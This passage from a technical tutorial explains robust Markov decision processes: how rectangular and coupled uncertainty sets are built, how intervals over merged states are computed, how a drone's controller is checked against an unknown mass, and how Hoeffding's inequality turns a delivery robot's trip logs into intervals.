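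The two-route example is even simpler, because each trip either succeeds or fails. Suppose the short route's success probability lies in [0.80, 0.98], which covers both floor conditions, and the long route's lies in [0.88, 0.92], which allows for some error in the estimate of 0.90. The worst cases are 0.80 and 0.88, so the robot now takes the long route, which guarantees a success probability of at least 0.88.

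This choice raises the robot's true success rate from 80 to 90 percent in a wet season, but lowers it from 95 to 90 percent with the usual mix of weather. A narrower set could change the decision again. If the operator knew that at least half of all trips would be dry, the short route's long-run success rate could not fall below 89 percent, and the robot would go back to it.

### Rectangular and coupled sets

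The robust Bellman equation assumes that nature's choice for one state-action pair doesn't restrict its choice for another, but not every uncertainty set has this property. Suilen and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with three unknown probabilities: $x$ and $y$ for two actions in the same state, and $z$ for an action in a different state.

- An (s,a)-rectangular set lets nature choose separately for every state and action. In the example, $x$, $y$ and $z$ can each take any value between 0.1 and 0.9.
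- An s-rectangular set may link the actions within a state but not different states. In the example, $y$ must be twice $x$, while $z$ is free.
- A coupled, or non-rectangular, set links different states as well. In the example, $y$ must be twice $x$ and $z$ must equal $x$.

Wiesemann and colleagues determined which policies are sufficient for each kind of set, and how hard it is to compute the robust value of a given policy. Their results, as Suilen and colleagues report them, apply to discounted returns and a kernel that nature fixes in advance. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its kernels.

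| Uncertainty set | Type of policy that is sufficient | Computing a policy's robust value |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, (s,a)-rectangular | One fixed action per state | Polynomial time |
| Convex, s-rectangular | Fixed odds for the actions in each state | Polynomial time |
| Convex, coupled | Random, dependent on the history | NP-hard |
| Not convex, (s,a)-rectangular | One fixed action per state | NP-hard |
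| Not convex, s-rectangular | Random, dependent on the history | NP-hard |
| Not convex, coupled | Random, dependent on the history | NP-hard |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its work grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. No such algorithm is known for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. These classifications apply to the hardest sets of each kind. Grand-Clément points out that the robust Bellman equation works even when (s,a)-rectangular sets are not convex, so a short list of candidate distributions for each state and action causes no difficulty.

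An ordinary MDP never requires random choices, but an s-rectangular set can make them worthwhile. Suppose action $a$ leads to a state worth 50 with probability $x$ and otherwise to one worth 100. Action $b$ swaps these probabilities. The planner knows only that $x$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Committing to $a$ gives 55 in the worst case, $x = 0.9$, and committing to $b$ gives 55 in its worst case, $x = 0.1$. A fair coin toss between the two actions gives 75 whatever $x$ is. These values come from an example by Suilen and colleagues, who stress that nature must choose $x$ without seeing the result of the toss. If nature sees the action first, the value drops back to 55.

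Memory helps when the set is not convex. In an example by Grand-Clément, the agent chooses between two actions at every second step. One action leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing. The set contains two kernels, which differ in which action is rewarded. An agent without memory can do no better than toss a coin each time, which earns about 4.9 at $\gamma = 0.95$. An agent that remembers the result of its first attempt knows which kernel it faces and earns about 9.3. If the set also contained all mixtures of the two kernels, nature could pick the one in which both actions succeed half the time, and the agent would have nothing to learn.

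The hardness result for coupled sets holds even when there is no choice of actions. Grand-Clément adapts a proof in which only one state has a reward and the states are linked by a constraint that the probabilities of entering each state add up to one. To keep the return low, nature has to delay the next visit to the rewarding state for as long as possible. The longest possible delay is a tour that visits every other state once before coming back. Deciding whether a network has such a tour is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard.

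A more sophisticated equation would not solve this problem. Grand-Clément proves that the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the uncertainty set is s-rectangular after all mixtures of its members are added.

### One mass, many transitions

Coupled sets are common in practice because one physical quantity usually affects many transitions. The drone with an unknown mass between 0.75 and 1.25 kg is such a case. Suppose it has to climb and then cross a gusty gap. A light drone climbs well but the wind pushes it around, while a heavy one struggles to climb but holds its course:

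| Mass | Success in the climb | Success in the gap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 kg | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 1.25 kg | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Separate worst cases | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

If the probabilities change linearly with the mass, every mass in between gives slightly more than 0.76, so the true guarantee is 0.76. A planner that treats the two transitions separately combines the heavy drone's climb with the light drone's crossing and gets 0.64, which is lower than the value for any mass in the range.

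The separate treatment is sound because the set of separate choices contains every combination that a real mass can produce, along with others that none can, and the minimum over a larger set cannot be higher. But it is pessimistic, which can affect the decision. If a detour succeeded with probability 0.70, this planner would take it and give up at least six percentage points of success probability. The gap also widens in relative terms as the flight gets longer. With five such climbs and crossings in a row, the coupled guarantee is 25 percent and the separate one is 11 percent.

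An s-rectangular set can recover part of the loss by limiting the total deviation across all the actions in a state, so that they cannot all be as bad as possible at once. Ho and colleagues write that this typically improves the resulting policy, for example when the set comes from data. Their algorithms for several such sets are orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP. To link different states, they point to Mannor and colleagues' k-rectangular sets and to Goyal and Grand-Clément's factor models, in which a few underlying factors determine all the transition probabilities. A factor model is the natural way to describe an unknown mass.

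### Fixed and time-varying nature

So far nature has chosen one kernel and kept it, but it could also choose a new one at every step. Iyengar called these assumptions static and dynamic uncertainty, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, working independently, called them time-stationary and time-varying. If the set has no links between states, the difference can matter only when the agent can return to a state, because otherwise nature never uses the same part of the kernel twice. If the set does link states, the difference can matter even when the agent never returns to a state.

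For (s,a)-rectangular sets, the robust value is the same whether or not nature can change its choice of distribution between visits, a result that Suilen and colleagues credit to Iyengar. In the robust Bellman equation, the worst distribution depends only on the state, the action and the values of the next states. These are the same on every visit, so nature gains nothing by changing its choice. Suilen and colleagues also cite a more recent result that, for discounted returns and convex s-rectangular sets, a nature with memory can do no more harm than one without.

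In other cases the two can differ widely. In the example with two kernels and two actions, the agent with a memory earns 9.3 because nature cannot change the kernel after the first attempt. If nature could change it, what the agent learned would be useless and the value would fall to 4.9. With a coupled set for the drone, if nature could change the mass in mid-flight, it would make the drone heavy for the climb and light for the gap, and the guarantee would be 0.64 again.

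For (s,a)-rectangular sets, this equivalence means the guarantee also covers a true kernel that changes over time, as long as it stays in the set. The inequality behind the guarantee holds for any distribution in $\mathcal P(s,a)$, so the environment can use a different one at each step, even one that depends on the entire history.

The same reasoning applies to the merged floors. Merging them violates the Markov assumption, and no single kernel describes the merged state. But the short route's success probability is between 0.80 and 0.98 on every trip, whatever happened earlier, so the guarantee of at least 0.80 still holds. Abstractions that store such intervals instead of averages rely on this.

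### What each shape of set can contain

Many uncertainty sets contain every kernel within some distance of a nominal model, the planner's single best guess. How large that distance should be depends mostly on the data. How it is measured determines which errors the set can include at all.

| Shape | What it limits | Can it include a next state that the nominal model rules out? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Each probability separately | Only if that state gets an interval reaching above zero |
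| Total variation or L1 ball | The total probability moved | Yes, any state in the model |
| Relative entropy ball | The ratio of each probability to its nominal value | No |
| Wasserstein ball | Probability moved times distance | Yes, most cheaply a nearby one |

Intervals suit a planner who has a separate error margin for each transition, but the margins add up. If an action has ten possible next states with a nominal probability of 0.1 each and a margin of 0.05, nature can raise five of them and lower the other five, moving a quarter of the probability at once. A total variation ball limits the sum directly. With a radius of 0.05, nature can move only 0.05 in total, from the best next states to the worst one. (Because the L1 distance is twice the total variation distance, the same ball has an L1 radius of 0.1.)

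The standard definition of an interval MDP, as Suilen and colleagues give it, requires a lower bound above zero for every transition that exists, so the same transitions are possible under every kernel in the set. This makes computation easier when the goal is to reach a target, because the algorithm first finds the states from which the target is reachable. The requirement also excludes transitions whose existence is uncertain. Methods from statistical model checking can work without this requirement.

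Relative entropy, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far a distribution $p$ lies from the nominal $\hat p$ by

$$D(p \,\|\, \hat p) = \sum_{s'} p(s') \log \frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}.$$

If $\hat p(s')$ is zero and $p(s')$ is not, the ratio is infinite and no finite radius is large enough to include $p$. For example, the machine from the previous section runs forever in its nominal model, but in reality it has a 1 percent chance of breaking down at each step. A relative entropy ball around that model contains only the model itself, however large the radius. The robust value at $\gamma = 0.99$ is therefore 100, the same as without any uncertainty set, while the true value is about 50.3. A total variation ball with a radius of 0.01 contains the true kernel and gives a robust value of 50.3.

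A planner using relative entropy can avoid the problem by giving every conceivable next state a small nominal probability. If the nominal chance of a breakdown is 0.0001, a radius of about 0.036 is enough to include a true chance of 0.01. The planner can also swap $p$ and $\hat p$ in the formula. The ball can then include distributions that allow new next states, but it can no longer include any that rule out a next state the nominal model allows.

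Wasserstein balls are useful when states have positions. Suppose the nominal model has a robot stop exactly on its mark, and the radius is 1 cm. The ball contains the kernel in which the robot always stops 1 cm off. It also contains one in which the robot stops on its mark 99 percent of the time and a metre away otherwise, because moving 1 percent of the probability by 100 cm counts as 1 cm. If there is a stairwell within a metre, the worst case includes the robot falling down it. A variant of the distance uses the square root of the average squared distance, which limits the error in that same 1 percent of cases to 10 cm.

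None of these sets can contain a state that the model lacks, such as a robot stuck behind the locked fire door, however large the radius. A missing state makes the second premise of the guarantee false.

### The price of caution

Critics of worst-case planning object that it is too cautious. The worst kernel may be very unlikely, the environment is not an adversary, and a plan that protects against every kernel in the set performs worse under most of them. In ordinary weather, the delivery robot succeeds about five fewer times per hundred trips on the long route than on the short one. A set that is too wide can also leave the planner with no basis for choosing. If the set allowed each route any success rate from 50% to 100%, the worst cases would be equal, and the criterion would rank the routes equally whatever their other differences.

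How much caution can cost depends on the size of the set. Neufeld and Sester (2024), in *Bounding the difference between the values of robust and non-robust Markov decision*, problems, assume that the true kernel lies in a Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ around the nominal one. They compare the robust value $\underline V$ with the best value $V^*$ that a planner could achieve if it knew the truth. Summing the series in their bound gives

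$$0 \le V^{*}(s_0) - \underline V(s_0) \le \frac{2\,(1+\gamma)\,L_r\,\rho}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L_P)}.$$

Here $L_r$ is the most the reward can change per unit of distance between states or actions, and $L_P$ is the same quantity for the true next-state distribution. The bound requires $\gamma L_P$ to be below 1, and it halves if the nominal model is exactly right. The robust policy's real return lies between $\underline V$ and $V^*$, so the bound also limits how far that return can fall below $V^*$.

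Neufeld and Sester apply this to an agent that bets on whether the next toss of ten coins will show more or fewer heads than the last. The nominal model, which assumes fair coins, is correct, and the constants are $L_r = 1$, $L_P = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.45$, so caution lowers the value by at most 2.6 times the radius. At $\gamma = 0.95$ the factor would be 39, so with a long horizon the bound can be large even when the radius is small.

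For total variation balls, the simulation lemma gives a similar result. If the true kernel lies in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, every other kernel in the ball is within $2\varepsilon$ of it. The value of the truly optimal policy under any of these kernels is therefore at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ below its true value, and the best robust value is at least this policy's worst-case value. At $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 7.6 out of 20, the same as the earlier bound on the loss from trusting the nominal model. By these bounds, robust planning risks no more than planning with the nominal model, but either may do better in a particular environment, as the two routes show.

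Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a different reply, based on the benefit of caution. They argue that the objection is hard to answer as long as only average performance is measured. They study single decisions, not sequences, and show that for a small uncertainty set the worst-case result is approximately the nominal average minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the size of the set and with how sensitive the decision is to errors in the model. Worst-case planning therefore balances average performance against sensitivity, and the size of the set determines how much weight sensitivity gets.

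The shape of the uncertainty set determines how an action's sensitivity to model error is measured. For relative entropy, the measure is the standard deviation of the results, and for total variation it is the difference between the best and worst possible results. Suppose one action leads to results of 0, 5 and 10 with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, for an average of 6. Another leads to 5 or 6 with equal probability, for an average of 5.5. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability can move among the results that each action already has, the worst cases are $6 - 10\varepsilon$ and $5.5 - \varepsilon$. The planner prefers the first action up to a radius $\varepsilon$ of about 0.056. Beyond that, it prefers the second, which has an average 0.5 lower but is one-tenth as sensitive.

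This is a better defence than the claim that robust decisions also do better on average. Gotoh and colleagues say that they sometimes do on new data, but that this is not guaranteed and the gain is likely to be small. They recommend computing the average and the sensitivity for a range of set sizes before choosing one. If robustness lowers the average a lot, it may be better to change the system than the set. In their inventory example, contracts that allow the return of unsold goods reduce the sensitivity directly. The equivalent for the delivery robot would be a moisture sensor, which would let the robot take the short route on dry days and the long one on wet days. This would keep the guarantee of 0.88 and raise the average success rate in the usual weather to about 97 percent.

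## Building an abstraction that covers the real system

Robust planning gives a guarantee only if the uncertainty set covers the true dynamics. Merging states that behave exactly alike adds no error. Usually the merged states differ, so the planner has to store bounds that hold for every one of them.

### Merging without error

A partition of the states into blocks is a bisimulation if any two states $s$ and $t$ in the same block agree on the reward of every action $a$ and on the probability of moving to every block $B$:

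$$r(s,a) = r(t,a), \qquad \sum_{s' \in B} P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{s' \in B} P(s' \mid t,a)$$

The two states may lead to different detailed states, as long as they lead to each block with the same probability. The averaging formula for abstract models then gives the same kernel for any choice of weights, because it averages equal numbers. The merged process is still an MDP, and its best plan is also best in the detailed model.

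A simple algorithm finds the coarsest such partition. It first groups states whose rewards agree for every action. It then splits any block whose members differ in their probability of reaching some other block, and repeats this until no block needs splitting. In a maze like Wang and colleagues' key-and-door world, two states that differ only in a colour end up in the same block if the colour affects neither the rewards nor the other variables.

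The delivery robot's dry and wet floors fail the test, because the short route succeeds with probability 0.98 on one and 0.80 on the other. Exact equality is also too strict for models estimated from data, because two corridors with success rates of 0.950 and 0.951 would have to stay separate.

Approximate bisimulation tolerates small differences. Suppose that within each block the rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon_r$, and the distributions over next blocks by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation distance. The averaged kernel is then within $\varepsilon$ of every member's own distribution. The proof of the simulation lemma still works with the extra error in the rewards, and the abstract model's optimal value is off by at most

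$$\frac{\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The loss from using the abstract model's best policy is at most twice this. If merged states differ as much as the two floors do ($\varepsilon = 0.18$), the second term is 68 at $\gamma = 0.95$, although no value can exceed 20. Over long horizons, the bound is informative only if the merged states are almost identical.

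A tolerance also means there may be no single best partition. If three corridors have success rates of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 and the tolerance is 0.05, the planner can merge the middle one with either of the others, but not all three.

### How merging destroys the Markov property

The merged floor is an example of combining states that are not alike. Suppose a dry floor is still dry on the next trip with probability 0.96, and a wet floor is still wet with probability 0.80. In the long run, five sixths of all trips are dry, as before. The robot cannot see the floor, but a failure on the short route is ten times as likely when the floor is wet, so the outcome of each trip helps predict the outcome of the next.

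| Latest trips on the short route | Chance of a wet floor on the next trip | Chance of success on the next trip |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 0.167 | 0.950 |
| One success | 0.147 | 0.954 |
| One failure | 0.547 | 0.882 |
| Two failures in a row | 0.742 | 0.846 |

The averaged model has a single entry for the short route, and any number the planner puts there will be wrong after most histories. The error also affects the decision. After one failure, the long route is the better choice, with a success rate of 0.90, but a planner that relies on the short route's average of 0.95 sends the robot back onto the wet floor.

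### Bounds over every member of a merged state

In 2000, Givan, Leach and Dean introduced bounded-parameter MDPs, which most researchers now call interval MDPs. To use one as an abstraction, the planner computes, for each abstract state $z$, action $a$ and next abstract state $z'$, the lowest and highest probability over all members of $z$:

$$\underline P(z' \mid z,a) = \min_{s \in z} \sum_{s' \in z'} P(s' \mid s,a), \qquad \overline P(z' \mid z,a) = \max_{s \in z} \sum_{s' \in z'} P(s' \mid s,a)$$

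These bounds cover the merged process even though no fixed kernel describes it. After any history $h$ that ends in $z$, the real system is in one of the members of $z$, with some probabilities $w_h(s)$. The chance that it moves to $z'$ next is

$$\Pr(z' \mid h, a) = \sum_{s \in z} w_h(s) \sum_{s' \in z'} P(s' \mid s,a).$$

This is a weighted average of the members' probabilities, and the history changes only the weights, so the average always lies between the lowest and highest of those probabilities. In the table above, every success probability lies between 0.80 and 0.98. If nature may choose a new distribution at every step, it can therefore reproduce the merged process exactly, so the policy's real value cannot be lower than its robust value.

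The argument requires that every action be available in all members of a merged state. If the members' rewards differ, the planner must use the lowest. The detailed model must also be correct, because the bounds account only for the error that merging adds. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) states the same requirement for systems with continuous states. It calls an abstraction sound if, for every point in a region and every action, the true distribution over the next regions lies in the uncertainty set.

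Taking the extremes discards all information about how often each member occurs. Suppose the robot has to complete ten deliveries in a row by the short route. With the weather pattern above, it completes all ten with probability about 65 percent. The interval model guarantees only $0.80^{10}$, or about 11 percent, because its worst case is a wet floor on every trip.

### From a continuous system to a finite set of intervals

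A drone's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a planner cannot go through the members of a merged state one by one. Badings and colleagues solve this problem with geometry and sampling. Their method applies to systems of the form

$$x_{k+1} = A(\alpha)\,x_k + B(\alpha)\,u_k + \eta_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the control input, $\eta_k$ random noise and $\alpha$ the unknown parameters. The matrices $A$ and $B$ may be any mixture of a few known extremes, which for the drone are the matrices for 0.75 kg and 1.25 kg. The noise has to be independent from step to step and always follow the same distribution. The planner doesn't need to know this distribution but must be able to draw samples from it. The task is to reach a goal region within $K$ steps without leaving a safe region.

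The construction begins by dividing the part of the safe region used for planning into smaller regions, each of which becomes one state of the interval MDP. One additional state represents everything outside that part, and entering it counts as a permanent failure.

Badings and colleagues next define each action by where it leads, because a fixed control input, such as "push forward with full force", takes different points of a region to different places. They use a nominal model, which has no noise and fixed parameter values $\hat\alpha$, and choose a collection of target sets. Action $a_\ell$ means "choose the input that takes the nominal model into target set $\mathcal T_\ell$". The action is available in a region only if a suitable input exists for every point in it. Two points may need different pushes, but under the nominal model both end up in the same target set. This removes much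 of the variation that merging points into a region would otherwise cause.

The real drone will miss the target set because its mass is not the nominal one. Its next state differs from the nominal prediction by the noise and by

$$\delta = \big[A(\alpha) - A(\hat\alpha)\big]x_k + \big[B(\alpha) - B(\hat\alpha)\big]u_k.$$

A push that speeds up the nominal drone by 5 m/s, for instance, speeds up the lightest possible one by 6.7 m/s. For each region $i$, the method computes a set $\Delta_i$ that contains every possible error, whatever the mass, the exact starting point and the push. Because the equations are linear, checking the corners of the region, the input range and the parameter range is enough.

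The noise enters through $N$ samples. For each sample $\eta$, the method takes every point of the target set, shifts it by every possible error in $\Delta_i$ and by $\eta$, and draws the smallest box around the result. If the noise takes this value, the next state must lie somewhere in the box, but nobody can tell where. To bound the probability of landing in a given region, the method then counts boxes:

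- If a box lies entirely inside the region, the drone certainly lands there. These boxes determine the lower bound.
- If a box at least touches the region, the drone may land there. These boxes determine the upper bound.

With only finitely many samples, both shares need a safety margin. If $\tilde R$ of the $N$ boxes touch the region, the upper bound is

$$\overline p = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{\tilde R}{N} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}\right\},$$

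where $\beta$ is the accepted chance that this bound is wrong. The lower bound $\underline p$ comes from a result in scenario optimization, a method for drawing conclusions from random samples of constraints. Suppose $R$ boxes lie inside the region. Then $\underline p$ is so low that, if each box had only this probability of lying inside, $R$ or more of the $N$ boxes would do so with a probability of just $\beta/N$. If no box lies inside, $\underline p$ is zero.

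For example, suppose that $N = 20{,}000$, $\beta = 2.2 \times 10^{-8}$, 12,000 boxes lie inside a region and 15,000 touch it. The interval is then about [0.58, 0.77]. The 3,000 boxes that straddle the boundary account for 0.15 of its width, and the margins for the finite sample add less than 0.05. More samples would shrink only the margins. Reducing the share of straddling boxes requires smaller boxes, for example from a narrower range of masses, or larger regions, which make the abstraction coarser.

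Once all the intervals are computed, robust value iteration over $K$ steps finds the policy with the highest worst-case probability of success. An onboard computer then translates this policy into pushes. At each step it measures the drone's position and speed, looks up the action for the current region and the time left, and solves a small optimization problem to find the push that takes the nominal model as close as possible to the centre of the target set.

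### The theorem and its confidence level

Let $V(x_0, \alpha, c)$ be the true probability that the resulting controller $c$ completes the task from starting point $x_0$ if the parameters are $\alpha$, and let $\underline V$ be the robust value in the interval MDP. Badings and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb P\big\{ V(x_0, \alpha, c) \ge \underline V \big\} \ge 1 - 2\beta L M.$$

$L$ is the number of regions in the partition and $M$ is the number of actions. The interval MDP has at most $LM$ different intervals. Each has two ends, and each end is wrong with probability at most $\beta$, so the probability that at least one end is wrong is at most $2\beta LM$. If all the intervals are right, they cover every mass in the range, and the bound $\underline V$ holds by the argument for merged states.

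The confidence level refers to the noise samples that the planner draws in advance. An unlucky draw can make an interval too narrow, and the bound may then be false on every flight. If the partition has 480 regions and the planner defines 480 actions, a confidence of 99 percent requires $\beta = 0.01/(2 \times 480 \times 480)$, which is the value in the example above. Guarding against all 460,800 possible errors at once makes the margin on each upper bound 0.021, only about twice the 0.011 needed if a single bound had to hold with 99 percent confidence.

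The count of $LM$ holds only if an action has the same intervals wherever the drone takes it. But the error set $\Delta_i$ depends on the starting region $i$, so there could be as many as $L^2M$ different intervals. That would only increase the margin from 0.021 to 0.024. Badings and colleagues recommend replacing $LM$ with the number of different intervals in the finished model.

### The drone test

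To test the method, Badings and colleagues simulated a drone that had to reach position 8 or beyond within 12 steps while keeping its speed below 10 in either direction. The mass range was again 0.75 to 1.25 kg, and the nominal model used 1 kg. The partition had 24 by 20 regions, and the intervals came from 20,000 noise samples. The noise was almost zero, so nearly all the uncertainty came from the mass. For comparison, a second planner built the same kind of interval MDP but ignored the uncertainty about the mass.

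Each planner computed a controller and a guaranteed success probability for every starting region. The researchers then simulated drones of various masses and called a controller unsafe if its success rate was below the guaranteed probability. "Unsafe" here means that the guarantee is false, not that the drone will necessarily crash.

At the edge of the mass range, 6 percent of the controllers from the planner that ignored the uncertainty were unsafe, compared with none from the robust planner. In sample flights with a mass of 0.75 kg, the robust controller brought the drone to its goal, while the other let it leave the safe region. A test that added an unknown spring coefficient to the equations had the same outcome.

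The robust controllers also stayed safe well beyond the range, where the theorem gives no guarantee. This is probably because the method overestimates the possible errors in several ways. The set $\Delta_i$ allows for the error of a full push even if the controller pushes gently, the boxes are larger than the sets they enclose, and the intervals let the drone's mass change from one region to the next. The extra safety margin this creates depends on the problem, so a 1.4 kg drone might be safe in one task and not in another, and the planner would have no warning of the difference.

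The test also favoured the method because the simulated drone followed the same linear equations as the planner's model and differed only in its mass. The result therefore supports the method's treatment of unknown parameters, but it does not show how the method handles errors in the form of the equations.

### Influences that the state leaves out

The partition grows quickly with the number of variables. Badings and colleagues also applied their method to heating a five-room building, which has ten state variables: the temperatures of each room and each radiator. Partitioning all ten was infeasible, and even a two-room version exceeded the computer's memory.

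They therefore planned for each room separately and treated the heat from neighbouring rooms as an unknown disturbance. As long as every room stays between 18.5 and 23.5 °C, two rooms can differ by at most 5 °C, which limits the disturbance. The method adds all possible values of the disturbance to the error sets. The planning effort then grows only in proportion to the number of rooms. A planner can leave out a variable and still cover its influence if someone has thought of the variable and can bound its effect.

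Finer partitions gave better guarantees but took longer to compute. With 15 by 25 regions per room, the whole computation took less than 6 seconds. With 70 by 100, it took about 8 minutes, and the model had 82 million transitions.

A low guarantee doesn't show that the real system is unsafe. In a test on automatic anaesthetic delivery, the method found good controllers for most starting concentrations, but not when one of the three concentrations in the model began above about 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. There may be no controller that can keep such a patient within the safe limits, or the intervals may be too wide to prove that one can.

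### Sets tighter than intervals

Part of the pessimism comes from using intervals, because bounding each transition probability separately ignores what is known about groups of regions. Gracia and Lahijanian show this with a small example in which they divide the range of the noise into five cells, each with probability one fifth. From a certain starting region, noise in the first cell always leads to region 1 or 2, noise in the second to region 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, which leads to region 5 or 6.

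All six intervals have a lower bound of zero, because no cell always leads to the same region. The upper bounds are one fifth for regions 1 and 6, which only one cell can reach, and two fifths for the others. These intervals allow a distribution with one fifth on region 1 and two fifths each on regions 2 and 3. The real system can't behave like this, because the fifth noise cell always leads to region 5 or 6.

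Gracia and Lahijanian therefore propose storing the probabilities of the groups. In their set-valued MDP, each noise cell has its exact probability of one fifth, and nature only chooses which region of that cell's pair the system ends up in. If the six regions are worth 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the worst case under the intervals is $\tfrac15 \times 0 + \tfrac25 \times 1 + \tfrac25 \times 2 = 1.2$. In the set-valued model, nature picks the worse region of each pair and the average is $(0+1+2+3+4)/5 = 2$, so the guarantee rises by two thirds without a finer partition or new data.

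For the same regions and noise cells, the set-valued model provably never allows a distribution that the interval model excludes, even if the interval model adds intervals for groups of regions. Planning is also simple, because the planner finds the worst case by taking the worst region in each group, whereas intervals on groups require it to solve linear optimization problems. The main drawback is memory use, since the model has to store a group of regions for every state, action and noise cell.

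The dynamics may be nonlinear, but they must be known well enough to compute, at least roughly, where the system can go from each region under each noise cell. The noise must be independent from step to step, and its distribution must be known. Knowing the distribution is the hardest of these conditions to meet in practice.

### Uncertain noise and unknown dynamics

Gracia, Boskos and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty*, drop the condition that the noise distribution is known. In the systems they study, a controller switches between modes, each with known and possibly nonlinear dynamics. The noise adds to the next state, and its distribution lies within a known Wasserstein distance of a nominal one. Their method first uses the nominal noise to compute intervals for the transition probabilities, which account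 for the merging of points into regions. It then widens the set of transition probabilities to allow for every other noise distribution within that distance. The guarantee also holds if the noise distribution changes after the planner has built the model, as long as it stays within the same distance of the nominal one.

Their method also works if some lower bounds are zero. This is useful when the nominal distribution comes from samples, because a finite sample never contains the most extreme gusts the real noise can produce. Zero lower bounds cause no problem in a task with a fixed number of steps, such as the drone's, but without a time limit they can make the guarantee useless. If each attempt to get through a door succeeds with a probability between 0.001 and 0.1, a robot that keeps trying will get through eventually. If the interval starts at zero, the guaranteed probability of ever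 getting through is zero.

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) calls an interval MDP stable if every transition it allows has a lower probability bound above zero. The paper considers requirements on behaviour that never ends, such as returning to a charging station again and again. For stable models, the automata that track such requirements in ordinary MDPs are sufficient. In other models, nature can remove transitions by setting their probability to zero, and the planner needs a more restricted class of automata, developed for games against an opponent.

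Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, use only recorded pairs of a state and the state that followed it, without any equations. To estimate where the system goes from a point $x$, their method gives more weight to recorded transitions that began close to $x$, and spreads each recorded next state into a small bell curve. The weighted sum of these curves is the estimated probability density for the next state. The lowest and highest estimates over all points of a region form the interval.

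As the number of records $n$ grows, the error of these estimates shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(3+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of state variables. Halving the error takes about 32 times as much data with two variables and about 8,000 times as much with ten. The proof assumes independent noise and a transition density that changes smoothly with both the current and the next state. A drone that bounces off a wall may violate the smoothness assumption.

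This guarantee is weaker than that of Badings and colleagues because it holds only as the data grow without limit. The intervals contain no margin for estimation error, so with any finite number of records they may miss the true probabilities. Zhang and Soudjani do show that the errors can change the model's upper bound on the probability of success by at most the error of a single transition probability times the number of steps and the number of regions. With the drone's 12 steps and 480 regions, the multiplier is 5,760, so this limit is informative only if each probability is accurate to better than 0.0002.

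| Method | What it assumes about the dynamics | What it assumes about the noise | When the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badings and colleagues | Linear, with parameters in a known range | Independent, with an unknown distribution that the planner can sample | With a chosen confidence, for a finite sample |
| Gracia and Lahijanian | Known, possibly nonlinear | Independent, with a known distribution | Always |
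| Gracia and colleagues | Known in each mode, possibly nonlinear | Independent and additive, within a known distance of a nominal distribution | For every noise distribution within that distance |
| Zhang and Soudjani | Unknown, with a smooth transition density | Independent, with an unknown distribution | In the limit of unlimited data |

All four methods assume that the noise at one step is independent of the noise at earlier steps. Real wind often violates this assumption because a gust can last several steps. A drone that has just drifted left is then more likely to drift left again, and the true probabilities may lie outside intervals that the planner computed from independent samples. The planner can add the current wind to the state, which makes the partition larger, or treat it as a bounded disturbance, like the heat from the neighbouring rooms. The disturbance approach needs no wind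 sensor, but its worst case includes the strongest gust at every step.

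## Estimating the set from data

The intervals of an abstraction cover a merged state only if the planner knows the probabilities of its members. Usually the planner has to estimate these from a log of past transitions. Because the estimates have some error, the planner makes the uncertainty set large enough to contain the true kernel with a chosen probability $1-\delta$, such as 95 percent. The drone study did this by counting boxes around noise samples. For logged transitions, the usual tools are two statistical inequalities, one for a single probability and one for a whole distribution.

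### An interval for one transition

Suppose a log contains $n$ attempts at an action in some state, and a share $\hat p$ of them led to a particular next state. If the attempts are independent and the true probability $p$ is the same each time, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the radius of the interval:

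$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Halving the radius takes four times as much data. Raising the confidence level requires less additional data, because $\delta$ appears only inside the logarithm. With the same amount of data, going from 95 to 99.9 percent confidence makes the interval only 44 percent wider.

Suppose the delivery robot has completed 950 of 1,000 trips on the short route. With $\delta = 0.05$, the radius is 0.043 and the interval is about [0.907, 0.993]. The lower end is above the long route's success rate of 0.90, so a robust planner sends the robot down the short route and guarantees a success rate of 90.7 percent. In a wet season the robot succeeds on only 80 percent of its trips, which is below the interval, so the guarantee fails.

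The arithmetic is right. What went wrong is the assumption that future trips resemble past ones. The wet-season rate of 0.80 lies far outside the interval, and more trips with the same mix of weather only push it further out:

| Trips logged, 95 percent successful | Radius | Interval | Contains 0.80? | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.175 | [0.775, 1] | Yes | Long route |
| 100 | 0.136 | [0.814, 1] | No | Long route |
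| 1,000 | 0.043 | [0.907, 0.993] | No | Short route |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | [0.936, 0.964] | No | Short route |

After 60 trips, the planner still takes the long route, which happens to be the right choice for a wet season. The interval excludes 0.80 from the 82nd trip on, and the planner prefers the short route from the 738th trip on, even though the added trips provide no new information about wet floors.

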